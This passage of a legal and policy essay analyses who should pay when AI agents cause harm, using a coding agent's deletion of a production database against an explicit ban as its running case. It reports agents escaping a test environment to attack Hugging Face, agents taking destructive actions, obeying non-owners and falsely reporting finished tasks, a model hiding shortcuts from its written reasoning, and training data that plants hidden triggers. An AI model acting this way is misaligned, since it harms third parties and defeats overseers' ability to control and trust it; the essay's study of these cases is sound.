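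The law does not currently go that far. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement* of agency law says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person who uses it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that in England an employer can be liable for an employee's use of AI. But an AI system cannot itself commit a legal wrong for which the employer could be liable. IMDA's group briefly considered agency, then concentrated on contract and negligence.

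The argument for extending the rule is nevertheless strong. If a PocketOS engineer carelessly deletes a database and someone is hurt as a result, PocketOS is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the engineer properly. If PocketOS gives the same job to an agent that makes the same mistake, the victim has to prove that PocketOS itself was careless. A business could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, which seems hard to justify.

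Courts have already attributed an AI system's words to the business that deploys it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travel. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer's loss was purely financial, but he had relied on information that the airline gave him directly. PocketOS gave the motorists no such information.

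Attributing knowledge is harder. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a technical failure led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Singapore court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program and upheld the trades. That method suits software that follows fixed rules, but a model's developer may never have thought about the situation in which an agent later acts, so it could let every company plead ignorance.

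### American statutes and bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create a duty of care or specify how several companies should share a loss. A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Under the statute, Cursor could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that PocketOS's token was to blame.

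The federal government has relied on the threat of lawsuits instead of new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable. For example, the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent.

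Two proposals in Congress address this gap differently. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. A draft that Representative Lori Trahan released in October would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's draft would help more victims but, like joint custody, would make developers pay for deployers' carelessness.

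### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the filing's figure as about 700 agents and reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

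The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

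OpenAI had acknowledged in an August report that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

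In a negligence case, that reply could help OpenAI argue that it had met the ordinary standard of care, if other careful laboratories had used similar safeguards, though a court may find a whole industry careless. The reply could also harm OpenAI, because it is difficult to call a problem unforeseeable when every laboratory has identified it.

California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that the public shares. It does not claim negligence, although many of its allegations would fit a negligence claim. The state wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover its losses. Florida's June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT did include claims of common-law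 negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

California's case is also unlikely to settle how several companies should share responsibility. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Under divided custody, it would have had custody of both structure and behaviour.

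### When everyone has taken care

The most serious objection to negligence is that a victim may get nothing when every company has been careful. The UK statement accepts this result. It says that when no one is at fault and the harm is outside the narrow scope of English product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means on the victim.

Defenders of negligence, like defenders of product liability, can reply that such cases are rarer than they seem, because reasonable care includes limiting what an unpredictable agent can do. But this reply has limits, because a court that treated every accident as proof that the agent should have had fewer powers would be imposing strict liability while still making the victim pay for a trial about fault.

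Defenders of negligence can also point out that people harmed by careful humans sometimes receive nothing, as when a surgeon does everything properly and still loses a patient. The comparison is weaker for an ordinary slip by an employee, because the slip is itself careless and the employer is liable for it. When an agent makes an equivalent slip, the developer, deployer and user may all have been careful.

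English law already protects some victims in this position. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the UK statement, a hospital trust cannot delegate its duty to protect patients, so it could be liable to a patient for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then claim a contribution from the developer. Courts reserve non-delegable duties for special relationships, and a rental customer's relationship with PocketOS would not qualify.

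IMDA's group considered strict liability, including a version in which one party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from those at fault. This would keep victims out of the dispute between companies, but the group worried that liability might have no clear limits and that other parties might take less care. Those are good reasons to define strict liability narrowly, but they don't address the problem that, under negligence, someone who breaks a leg because a well-tested agent made an unusual error would get no compensation.

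## Whether a harmful act can be traced to structure or behaviour

Every liability rule requires some evidence of why an agent caused harm, but divided custody requires the most, because which company pays depends on whether the harm is traced to the agent's structure or its behaviour. In the PocketOS incident, four companies would hold all of that evidence between them, leaving the motorists without any.

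| Record | What it can help to establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and training history | Whether the model already had the tendency | Anthropic |
| Version of the agent software and its standing instructions | What the software told the model and which commands it let through | Cursor |
| Project rules and files as they stood that day | What the agent had to obey and what it could find | PocketOS |
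| Text sent to the model and its replies | What the model had received before each step | Cursor and Anthropic, for as long as they keep it |
| Tool calls | The exact command and its timing | Cursor and Railway |
| Permissions | What the token allowed and who created it | Railway and PocketOS |
| Approval settings | Whether a person could have stopped the command | Cursor and PocketOS |

Each company mostly holds the records of its own conduct, so it has a reason to release them selectively. This makes overlapping records valuable. For example, Railway's server records can confirm or contradict Cursor's account of the command.

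### Re-running the deletion

An investigator can learn what happened from records, but to find out why, they will usually have to run the agent again with one thing changed. For the PocketOS deletion, this would require a copy of the staging environment, a dummy database, the same versions of Claude and Cursor, the same project rules and the same credential mismatch.

| Change | If the agent stops trying to delete data | If it keeps trying |
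|---|---|---|
| Use another model in Cursor | The cause probably lies in Claude, or in how Claude and Cursor work together | The cause probably lies in Cursor's software or PocketOS's set-up |
| Run Claude in another coding agent | The cause probably lies in Cursor's software, or in the combination | The cause probably lies in Claude or PocketOS's set-up |
| Remove the token from the file | The agent acted only because it found a credential | The agent looks for other ways to delete data |
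| Limit the token to web domains | The agent could see the limit and respected it | The model's tendency remains, but Railway refuses the command |

The last test shows why the investigator must count attempts as well as completed deletions. With a limited token, no deletion would succeed even if the model tried every time, so anyone who counted only completed deletions would always blame the token.

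Suppose the original set-up produces 20 deletions in 100 runs, a more cautious model with the same token produces two, and neither model produces any with a limited token. Changing the model alone prevents 18 deletions and changing the token alone prevents all 20, so the two effects add up to 38, more than the 20 deletions there were to prevent.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds across every possible order of introducing the factors. The same arithmetic works for a model and a token. Switching to the riskier model adds no deletions with the limited token and 18 with the broad one, an average of 9. Switching to the broad token adds 2 deletions with the cautious model and 20 with the riskier one, an average of 11. The model therefore accounts for 45% of the added deletions and the token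 for 55%.

These percentages are less informative than they look. If the cautious model never deleted anything, each factor would be strictly necessary and the method would assign each exactly half, however careless either company had been. French law already applies that equal split when two drones collide, without re-runs. The percentages also depend on which cautious model the investigator chooses for comparison.

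Because a model's output varies from run to run, one successful re-run proves little. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each run with a changed step to a control run that repeats the original step. Rare failures take many re-runs to reproduce. If the deletion happened once in 1,000 attempts at the task, an investigator would need about 3,000 re-runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The re-run must also start from the same state as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that investigators should measure whether it does rather than assume so. It cites an experiment on software repairs in which agents had a per-bug success rate of 58.9% when they started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier work had left it. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures. The cause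 of a failure may therefore predate the run in which it occurs, as did the token in PocketOS's unrelated file.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates whether a reconstructed run is fit for analysis from whether any diagnosis is accurate. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) requires, among other things, that a re-run have the exact model version and a way to recreate the environment and the side effects of the agent's actions. For a hosted model, only the developer can guarantee the exact version, and it may have withdrawn that version before the case reaches court. Published weights are better for victims in this respect, because a victim's expert can test an identical copy without the developer's help.

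### How well AI finds the faulty step

Re-runs are expensive, so researchers have also tested whether language models can find a mistake by reading the record. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each failure, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. At best, language models at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

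Newer models are much better at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of failures. The best model found the right step 52% of the time in short records, which averaged nine steps, and 39% of the time in long ones, which averaged 29. The best results for naming the agent were 67% in short records and 82% in long ones.

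English civil courts accept a fact as proved if it is more likely than not to be true. A tool that is wrong about most long records does not meet that standard by itself, though a human expert could use it to decide where to look.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small models contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. When asked directly, one model identified the step in at most 14% of the short records, while a simple classifier trained on its internal activity identified it in 48%. This technique requires access to the weights, so the developer of a hosted model could use it but a victim's expert could not.

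Fuller records also make failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 220 failures from three systems, one of them a single coding agent, and recorded each component's inputs and outputs. With the full records, an AI investigator identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Re-running parts of the task raised the step figure only slightly, to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the failures in the 2025 collection cannot be reliably traced from the agents' outputs alone.

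A court therefore needs the text the model received at least as much as it needs a list of the agent's actions. In the PocketOS incident, only Cursor and Anthropic are likely to have all of that text.

Human experts do not always agree on the right answer either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert considered a cause of failure, all three agreed on only 16.2%, while 56.1% were identified by just one. They often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the system should have approached the task. The paper argues that AI models perform much better than the earlier test suggests if the scoring allows for several reasonable answers. Accepting several answers helps engineers, who can fix several steps, but when custody is divided, a court normally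 has to choose one cause.

### From the faulty step to the responsible party

In the PocketOS incident, nobody disputes which command deleted the data, but that does not settle who should pay, because all four companies had a part in the deletion. The "agents" in the experiments are software components, and one company may have supplied all of them.

Choosing which step to blame can also involve an unstated judgment about responsibility. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, whereas Chen and colleagues blame a later component if its job was to catch the error and it failed. An investigator following Zhang might select the moment when the agent picked up the token. One following Chen could instead blame Cursor's guardrails, if their job was to stop destructive commands. Lawyers would recognise this as a disagreement about who had a duty to prevent the harm, and re-running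 the agent cannot resolve it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how people in different roles can contribute to the same failure. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, memory and extensive control over their own virtual machines. In the study, the provider is the company that supplies the model, and the owner is the person who configures the agent and controls its permissions. A non-owner can communicate with the agent but has no authority over it.

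Agents in the study obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. When an agent obeys a non-owner, that person gave the instruction, the owner granted the access that makes the instruction harmful, and the provider trained a model that does not reliably check who is in charge. In another case, an agent responded to a conflict over confidentiality by disabling its email program. Its set-up included no tool for deleting an email, and the agent did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. The people who raised the conflict, the incomplete set-up and the model's excessive response all contributed to the outcome.

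Divided custody covers the owner and the provider, but not a non-owner who interferes with the agent, because that person has custody of neither its structure nor its behaviour. A victim could sue the non-owner for fault, if anyone can identify them. The owner and the provider would still be responsible for their own contributions to the harm, since a known type of interference rarely counts as an external cause that would excuse them.

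The study also shows that some evidence is unreliable. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not, so investigators need server records as well as the agent's account. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so the instructions on file after an incident may not be the ones the owner wrote, and investigators may be unable to tell unless someone has kept earlier versions. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and did not measure how often they occur. The agents resisted some attempts to exploit them, including requests to forge emails and tamper with data.

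### Silent shortcuts and combined training data

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator would naturally read it for an explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents Google's safety work on a new model, includes an example of how such reasoning can become misleading. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and, in one training run, accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

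During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

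A model's written reasoning is useful evidence when it describes a shortcut, but the absence of such a description proves little. Only the developer knows whether training penalised what the model wrote, so a court should ask the developer about this before relying on the reasoning. The same caution applies to Yao's test.

A different problem arises when no single contribution contains the fault. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had generated the lists for a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers then trained it on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Neither set of lists contained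 a German word.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists gave the model a contrast that let it connect German with the name instead of the task. They found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. A model given examples of cheating under a prompt that asked for cheating gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Adding ordinary examples raised that rate to 15.7% but did not change the rate under a normal prompt.

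An auditor who tested each supplier's data separately would find neither set harmful. A re-run without one of the sets would not show which supplier was responsible, because removing either set removes the fault. Under the usual test of causation, both suppliers caused the fault, even though one supplied entirely ordinary data. A court could still blame the supplier whose data carried the tendency, but it would need to examine the data as well as the test results.

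This strengthens Meunier's objection that nobody can tell which part of an error comes from the original model, because sometimes there may be no separate part. However, Clarke and colleagues mixed the data in a single training run, so their experiments do not show that the same thing happens when a developer trains a model and a deployer later fine-tunes it. If it does, the Florida test would attribute the fault to the deployer because it did not exist before the fine-tuning, even though the developer's data had helped to create it.

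### Disclosure, presumptions and duties to keep logs

The EU's new product liability directive responds to these difficulties by changing who must produce evidence and who must prove what. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is thousands of pages of tool calls. Defendants can similarly ask for evidence from claimants.

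Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but then provides several presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of risk that caused the damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

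The court must also presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Finally, it must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

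The motorist who broke a leg because a brake fault was missing from the restored database could argue that deleting a production database against an explicit ban was an obvious malfunction. That argument could establish the defect without training records. The causal link would be harder to prove, since a broken leg is not a typical result of deleted data. The motorist would have to prove the chain from the deletion to the crash, or show that the link was likely but excessively difficult to prove.

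The presumptions suit AI agents because they don't require the victim to separate the model from the software around it. The motorist could sue Cursor and leave Cursor to dispute the model's role with Anthropic. But Articles 9 and 10 apply only to product liability claims. They would not help the stranded motorists, whose losses the directive does not cover, or anyone suing PocketOS as a custodian. In France, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure partly fills the gap by letting a judge order measures to preserve or establish evidence before any trial.

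Disclosure is also of little use if a company kept few logs, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. The directive's preamble addresses this only where another law requires a product to record information. It treats a product that lacks the means to do so as in breach of safety requirements.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside these rules. Even where they apply, six months is short compared with the three years in which a victim can usually bring a product liability claim. A better rule would require companies to preserve the relevant records as soon as they learn of a serious incident. Even without such a rule, companies in England have a reason to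 keep these records, because courts may draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing.

### Responsibility graphs and agent identities

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way for a court to organise the evidence it has. The court would examine how far the system pursued goals, how far it predicted consequences, and what safeguards it had, as proxies for intent, foresight and reasonable care. This would not make the AI a legal person. A causal graph would then connect the system to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users whose choices shaped it, and help the court divide responsibility among them.

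In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for the copying, and no one can sue the agents. The graph would let a court trace the copying to the people who designed, configured and started the system.

A graph of the PocketOS deletion could include Railway and show separately that PocketOS's token made the deletion possible and that Railway's lack of an undo period made it worse. But an arrow in the graph does not prove causation, so each disputed arrow would need evidence such as a re-run. A model's prediction of a risk is also doubtful evidence that its developers foresaw it, because the model may generate text about a risk none of them considered. The safeguards are better evidence of foresight because people chose them.

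Sometimes it is hard to find any human responsible for an AI's action. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call linking each AI action to a responsible human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They distinguish it from "thick" identification, which separates the AI agents themselves into stable units with coherent goals.

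One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every act on its behalf would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the act to the entity and its owners. Its proponents expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, so they discuss legal mandates.

Certificates would work well for contracts and payments, because the law could refuse to recognise a transaction without one. They would be less effective against physical or digital damage, because a command without a certificate can still delete a database unless the receiving service checks for one. Thin identification would help most with the anonymous agents that Krook describes. It would have added little in the PocketOS incident, where everyone knew which companies were involved but it was difficult to separate their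 contributions.

### Who loses if the cause stays unknown

Suppose the injured motorist has shown that the agent's deletion of the data led to the crash, but nobody can establish whether the model, Cursor's software or PocketOS's set-up caused the deletion.

| Rule | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Divided custody | The custodian of structure, if the court applies the *Pouyanne* presumption; otherwise the motorist |
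| Joint custody | Whichever custodian the motorist sues, subject to its claims against the others |
| Single operator | The operator, which may be unable to prove a claim for recourse |
| Product liability | Cursor, if the motorist proves a defect or benefits from a presumption that Cursor cannot rebut; otherwise the motorist |
| Negligence | The motorist, unless there is enough evidence that a particular company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the crash |

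Even with the *Pouyanne* presumption, the motorist might have to prove whose part of the structure was at fault, using records that only Anthropic and Cursor hold. A court could avoid this by presuming that the company that supplied the finished agent has custody of its whole structure unless that company proves otherwise. Cursor would then be in much the same position as under product liability, but for a wider range of losses.

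## Who can prevent the harm and who ends up paying

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so liability rules affect how often agents cause damage as well as who compensates the victim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which would place liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. When several parties can reduce the harm, one that never has to pay is likely to do too little to prevent it.

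Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the developer is generally the "least cost avoider" because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost through its prices. But a deployer can add protections that the developer cannot, and a rule that gives only one of them a reason to act may lead the other to skip an inexpensive precaution.

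### Two precautions against one loss

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a third party a loss of €1,000,000, and that the deployer can add an approval step for €5,000 while the developer can correct the model for €4,000. The expected loss is 2% of €1,000,000, or €20,000.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
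| Neither | €0 | 2% | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Approval step only | €5,000 | 0.8% | €8,000 | €13,000 |
| Model fix only | €4,000 | 1% | €10,000 | €14,000 |
| Both | €9,000 | 0.2% | €2,000 | €11,000 |

Taking both precautions costs the least overall. If each company considers only its own costs and they do not bargain with each other, whether they take both depends on the liability rule.

If only the deployer is liable, it adds the approval step, because €13,000 is less than €20,000. The developer pays nothing either way, so it doesn't fix the model. If only the developer is liable, it fixes the model and the deployer skips the approval step.

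Splitting the loss equally does not help, because neither company has a reason to act once the other has. If the developer has already fixed the model, the approval step would reduce the expected loss by another €8,000, but the deployer would save only €4,000 of that and the step costs €5,000. If the deployer has already added the step, the fix would reduce the expected loss by €6,000, but the developer would save only €3,000 and the fix costs €4,000. No other fixed split works either, since the deployer would have to bear more than 62.5% of the loss and the developer more than two-thirds, which together exceed 100%.

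A negligence rule leads both the deployer and the developer to take precautions if courts treat both precautions as reasonable care. A deployer that skipped its step would save €5,000 but face an expected liability of €10,000, even if the developer had fixed the model. A developer that skipped the fix would save €4,000 but face an expected liability of €8,000. Both therefore act, and because neither is careless, the victim bears the remaining €2,000 of expected loss.

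If the deployer is strictly liable but can recover in full from a careless developer, both also take their precautions. The developer fixes the model to avoid the €8,000 claim. The deployer adds the step because €5,000 plus the remaining €2,000 is less than €10,000. The victim is fully compensated.

| Rule | Precautions taken | Total expected cost | Expected loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
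| Deployer alone liable | Approval step | €13,000 | None |
| Developer alone liable | Model fix | €14,000 | None |
| Equal split | One of the two | €13,000 or €14,000 | None |
| Negligence | Both | €11,000 | €2,000 |
| Strict liability for the deployer, with recourse | Both | €11,000 | None |

The single-operator proposal achieves the last result only if recourse works in practice. Product liability alone is closer to the second row, because it gives a deployer that did not make the agent no reason to add an approval step. Joint custody with equal shares has the weakness of any equal split.

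Divided custody could work well or badly, depending on how courts assign blame. If courts blamed the model for, say, half of all accidents regardless of what the companies had done, each company would in effect bear a fixed share, and only one would take its precaution. If courts instead blamed whichever company had skipped its precaution, both would take theirs and the victim would still be compensated. But courts would then have to judge how careful each company had been, which custody is supposed to make unnecessary.

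Bargaining could correct some of these results. A deployer that was solely liable would gain €6,000 from the model fix, so it could pay the developer between €4,000 and €6,000 to make it. Large customers may be able to negotiate such a deal, but small firms that accept standard terms usually cannot. A fix may also protect thousands of customers, each of whom would prefer the others to pay for it.

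### When courts err or companies cannot pay

The last two rules depend on courts knowing which precautions were worth taking. If judges do not realise that the developer could have fixed the model, the developer has no reason to fix it under either rule, and the total expected cost rises to €13,000. Under negligence, the victim bears €8,000 of that. Strict liability shifts that amount to the deployer, so the victim does not pay for the court's mistake.

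The fix also stops being worth its cost to the developer if the deployer has less than a 50% chance of proving the developer careless, because the developer's expected liability then falls below €4,000. Yao generally prefers to examine how the human and the agent interacted, but accepts that pure strict liability serves victims better when evidence of that interaction is unavailable.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice law. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Suppose, in the example, that the deployer has added the step but the developer has not fixed the model. The fix would have prevented three-quarters of the accidents, so the developer would owe €750,000 for each one. Its expected liability would be €6,000, which still makes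 the €4,000 fix worthwhile. The court would need reliable accident rates, but would not have to determine what caused the particular accident.

The rules also depend on the companies being able to pay. Suppose the deployer has only €100,000. The approval step would then reduce its own expected payments by at most €1,200, so it would not spend €5,000 on that step. The deployer can reclaim from the developer only what it has paid, so the developer's expected liability would be at most €2,000, which is less than it should be and less than the cost of the fix. Neither company would act, and the victim would bear €18,000 of the €20,000 expected loss.

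Letting the victim sue the developer directly for the full amount would again give the developer a reason to fix the model. It would not persuade the deployer to add the step, because once the model has been fixed, the step is worth its cost only if the deployer has more than €625,000 to lose.

### Joint liability and the broken fairground ride

French law already separates paying the victim from sharing the cost. When several people are responsible for the same damage, courts hold each liable *in solidum*, for the whole loss, and leave them to settle their shares afterwards. Kahn (2026), in *Rupture de l’élastique de la nacelle d’un manège forain*, explains that no statute sets their shares and that judges have used several criteria:

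- If several were at fault, judges can divide the cost by the seriousness of each fault.
- If only some were at fault, they bear the whole cost.
- Judges sometimes look instead at how much each person's conduct or activity contributed to the damage.
- If nobody was at fault, judges have usually ordered equal shares.

On 18 February 2026, the Cour de cassation departed from equal shares in a case about a fairground ride that propelled a passenger compartment nearly 40 metres into the air on elastic cords. In August 2015, one of the cords broke and a woman suffered several fractures in her left leg. The operator had a strict contractual duty to keep her safe, so it had to compensate her in full. The operator and its insurer then claimed against Diagoline, the producer of the cords.

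The appeal court in Bourges held both companies liable without fault and made Diagoline repay half. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the judgment. It held that a professional who has to compensate a victim under a strict safety duty after using a defective product can recover the full amount from the producer if the professional committed no fault in using the product. The appeal court in Orléans must now reconsider how much Diagoline owes.

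The court was also lenient about proof of the defect. An expert had listed several possible causes, including poor storage by the operator, and a video taken before the accident showed wear on the cord. But the operator had not exceeded the permitted number of jumps, and heat was normal for a cord sold for outdoor summer rides. The court accepted that people can expect such a cord not to break during a ride.

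The decision helps deployers of AI agents, because a careful business that has paid a victim could seek full repayment, rather than half, from the maker of a defective agent. French courts apply an equal split when two drones collide, but the decision makes that split a weaker model for recourse between PocketOS and Anthropic. However, the decision concerned a strict contractual duty, so a court would have to extend it to cover a business held liable as a custodian. It also rests on the producer's liability for defects, so it probably would not help a deployer recover compensation it paid for losses that product liability does not cover.

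PocketOS would find it particularly hard to show that it used the agent without fault, because it had left a powerful token in a file. It could reply that developers often leave credentials in files and that an agent's maker should expect this, just as Diagoline should have expected summer heat. That reply supports a finding that the agent was defective, but PocketOS may still have been careless even if the maker should have foreseen what it did.

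In the numerical example, a court that treated every remaining accident as proof of a defect would move the last €2,000 from the deployer to the developer. The developer would still fix the model, because it would then pay €6,000 in total instead of €8,000. The deployer would add the step only if skipping it cost more than €5,000, so courts would have to make a careless deployer bear more than half the loss. Kahn finds it unclear whether the Cour de cassation based full recourse on fault or on causation, and would like parliament to choose. The new product liability directive lets national law decide how costs are shared.

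Some American rules make the victim's own claim depend on percentages of fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in certain discrimination cases. The paper also cites research by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would bar the victim from recovering anything. This suggests that percentages of fault partly reflect the result jurors want. A rule that made a developer pay the whole loss once its share of fault passed some threshold could influence jurors in a similar way.

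### Caps and indemnities

Contracts can cancel the recourse that liability law provides. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude liability for lost profits and lost data. As far as the law allows, these limits apply to claims in contract, negligence and strict product liability.

Suppose the deployer in the example pays the developer €20,000 a year and their contract contains the same cap. If the developer skipped the €4,000 fix, its expected recourse payment would be only €160. The deployer would remain liable to the victim for the full €1 million.

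An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. Anthropic indemnifies business customers only against intellectual property claims, so it would not have to cover a customer's liability for a motorist's broken leg. The customer must indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies. The cap does not apply to either indemnity. If a motorist sued Anthropic directly, Anthropic might try to recover the money from its customer by arguing that the claim related to the customer's inputs. The customer could answer that the indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

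The terms for Cursor, now named Grok Build, put even more risk on the user. Under the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, a user who lets the software run code without confirmation is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", expressly including data loss. Anysphere also caps its total liability to the user at $100 or the user's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater. A firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. For companies with a separate *Master Services Agreement*, that contract applies instead.

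The terms in force during the PocketOS incident may have differed from these current ones. If they were similar, PocketOS would have had little to gain from suing Cursor's developer, Anysphere. The agent deleted a database in nine seconds without anyone's approval, so it was presumably running commands automatically, and Anysphere could have relied on both the clause and the cap.

Some cap is defensible, because a developer that earns a few hundred euros from a customer cannot insure every business the customer might run. Anthropic's terms leave the customer to judge "where human review is appropriate", and the customer often knows much better than the developer what a mistake would cost. But a cap tied to fees is just as low when the developer has ignored a known fault as when the deployer has been reckless. Exempting known, uncorrected faults from the cap would leave the developer with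 more incentive to fix the model.

A contract between a deployer and its suppliers does not bind the person harmed. Liability caps in that contract therefore make the person's direct claim against a developer more important, particularly when the deployer is insolvent.

### Insurance exclusions and new policies

Insurance can protect victims from a deployer's insolvency if the policy covers the agent. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies long covered AI losses only because their wording did not exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

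Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is an exclusion for product liability policies that removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, a definition that clearly includes coding agents. A similar exclusion applies to general liability policies. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin reports that insurers are increasingly applying to state regulators to use these exclusions.

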